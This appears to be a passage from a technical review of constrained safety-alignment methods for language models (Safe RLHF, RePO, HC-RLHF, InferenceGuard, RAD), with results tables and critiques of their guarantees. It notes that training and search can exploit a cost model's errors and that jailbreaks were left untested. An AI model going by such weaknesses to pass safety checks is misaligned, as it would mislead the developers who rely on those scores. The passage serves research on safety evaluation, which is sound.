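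A model that samples from its whole vocabulary cannot meet the strict condition, because it gives every possible response some probability. The maximum on $\lambda$ also lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty. Peng and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to find a model that meets the condition, and aim for safety on nearly all responses.

One of the RePO paper's experiments tests the formulation fairly directly. It starts from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the expected-cost constraint didn't make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The paper also compares finished models, and one baseline is SACPO, which limits average cost too but learns directly from preference pairs.

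| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | No safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
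| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's average cost was well below zero, yet 23 percent of its responses were unsafe. RePO was safer and slightly raised the helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. However, the cost model used to measure RePO's safety was the same one it was trained against. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe on a different set of prompts. It also ranked SACPO above Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, while the cost model ranked Safe RLHF higher.

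### Confidence in the average

A limit on the average can also fail because developers estimate the average from a finite sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They require

$$\Pr\left(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and the outer probability refers to the data the algorithm happens to receive.

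HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a final test. On the rest, it trains the model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then uses the test prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is low enough, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the earlier model.

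This doesn't stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. In the ten-prompt example, the standard deviation of the costs is 2.7. With 1,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound is $-2.1 + 1.28 \times 2.7/\sqrt{1000}$, or about −2.0, so the model passes easily even though one answer in ten is harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts and $\delta = 0.1$. None of the returned models was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs would be about 4 percent, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

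With one run per threshold on Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12. This is expected because HC-RLHF trains with a margin, and Safe RLHF might have done the same with a stricter training threshold. HC-RLHF's algorithm as printed also compares the upper bound with zero instead of $\tau$. This makes no difference at $\tau = 0$, but at $\tau = -9$ the algorithm would accept a model with an average cost of −5.

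### A budget while the model writes

The remaining approach leaves the model's weights alone and controls how it generates each answer. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Their constraint is a cost budget $d$ for each answer:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(x, y_{\le t}) \le d \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

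They add the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL, and give an infinite penalty to any answer that uses up the budget. They prove that Sauté RL's almost-sure guarantee still holds when the policy takes the language model's internal activations as input instead of its text.

The practical method, InferenceGuard, combines a search with a large finite penalty. The search generates several possible continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats this until the answers are complete. A small critic network uses the language model's internal activations to predict both the final helpfulness and whether the answer will end within budget. If the critic predicts an overrun, the search applies the penalty to that continuation. When no continuation looks safe, the search avoids tokens it has already tried.

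InferenceGuard kept 91.04 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers and all of Beaver-v3's within a budget of 10 on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. So about 9 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers broke a constraint that, according to the theorem, holds almost surely. A finite search doesn't always find a safe answer, and a critic can be wrong. In such cases the system could return a fixed refusal, which is much easier to implement than an emergency stop for a robot.

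The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but Ji and colleagues take their costs from Dai and colleagues' cost model, which gives safe text negative scores. Unless the software sets negative scores to zero, the negative cost of a safe opening can offset the positive cost of a harmful ending, which is safety compensation within a single answer.

The search did better than similar methods that used a Lagrange multiplier. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but all of them broke the limit on individual answers and were too cautious on answers that were already safe.

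### The cost model and the prompts

All four methods limit the cost model's scores, which are only an estimate of harm. In Safe RLHF, the cost models labelled between 85 and 96 percent of test responses correctly, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53 percent of the time. Suppose a cost model recognises 86 percent of harmful answers and a search blocks every answer it recognises. The measured safety rate is then 100 percent, but 14 of every 100 harmful answers still get through. Optimisation can make this worse, because training and search both favour low scores, including those that are low by mistake. HC-RLHF's final test doesn't correct for this, because it uses the same cost model.

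The zero point of the cost scale can also be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues set it with the safe and unsafe labels, but in HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to that prompt leaves all these comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine which responses fall below zero. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore has no clear meaning in terms of harm.

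The guarantees also depend on which prompts people send. In the ten-prompt example, the average cost is below zero as long as fewer than a third of prompts are harmful. If that share rises from 10 to 40 percent, the average cost becomes 0.6 and the same model exceeds its limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts can weaken their guarantee. A limit on every answer doesn't depend on how common each prompt is, but RePO can learn only from prompts in its training data. InferenceGuard checks answers to the user's actual prompt, though its critic may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

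### Newer constraints and conflicting results

The expected-cost limit was still in use in August 2026, when *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied it to a very small model, Pythia-70m, with a cost model published by the Safe RLHF team. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several alternatives, but its own method moves the trade-off between reward and cost to inference time. Other papers from 2026 replace the constraint.

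Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint that needs no cost model during training. They take a set of safe example answers and measure how much fine-tuning increases the model's loss on each one. (A higher loss means that the model is less likely to give that answer.) If $\Delta_i$ is the increase for example $i$, the constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left(\Delta_i > \tau\right) \le \alpha,$$

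with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ in the main experiments. The 0-or-1 indicator has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the larger quantity $\max\{0,\,1+10(\Delta_i-0.1)\}$. This simplifies to $10\max\{0,\Delta_i\}$, so the method actually requires the average positive increase to be at most 0.005. Like RePO, it therefore limits an average in which improvements on some examples can't offset damage on others.

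Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method by fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks after making half the training examples harmful. On a sentiment task, 34.0 percent of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to harmful prompts were harmful after fine-tuning with their method, compared with 54.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.0 percent before it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 77.6 percent, close to the 78.6 percent before fine-tuning. But the original Llama model's rate, before Entesari and Fazlyab's own safety training, was 55.3 percent, so a constraint relative to a reference model can preserve that model's faults. None of the seven defences in the main comparison applies the same gradient method to an ordinary average, so it's unclear how much the new formulation contributes.

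Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_{\pi}(q)$ be the costs at quantile $q$ for the reference and the new model. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\}\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where the weights $w$ can emphasise the worst answers. The paper presents this as stronger than a limit on the average, but with equal weights it is weaker. The integral counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose every answer of the reference model costs 0, and the new model's answers cost −12 on nine prompts and 20 on the tenth. The integral is 10.8, which meets the paper's requirement of $\kappa = 10$. The average cost is −8.8, which fails the matching Safe RLHF limit of −10. The paper does state that its risk guarantee needs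 the deterioration to vanish, and expects this to happen as training converges.

The results on Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93 percent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92 percent for RAD with equal weights, 88 percent for RAD based on value at risk (a single quantile), and 97 percent for RAD based on conditional value at risk, which weights only the worst answers. The paper states that RAD models are consistently safer, but the equal-weight and value-at-risk versions, two of the seven tested, scored below Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini rated the conditional-value-at-risk version above Safe RLHF in 28.6 percent of comparisons and below it in 24.9 percent. This is close to a tie, because results differ by several percentage points between training runs.

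Researchers also disagree about whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Dai and colleagues say they often do, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that the two are positively correlated in language models. It reports that a model trained only for helpfulness was judged more harmless than its starting model in 60.7 percent of comparisons. The trained model's average cost was −0.57, so it would have satisfied an expected-cost limit of zero without any safety training. The answer probably depends on the prompts, since a careful reply to a medical question can be both helpful and safe, but a reply that helps someone commit a crime is harmful.
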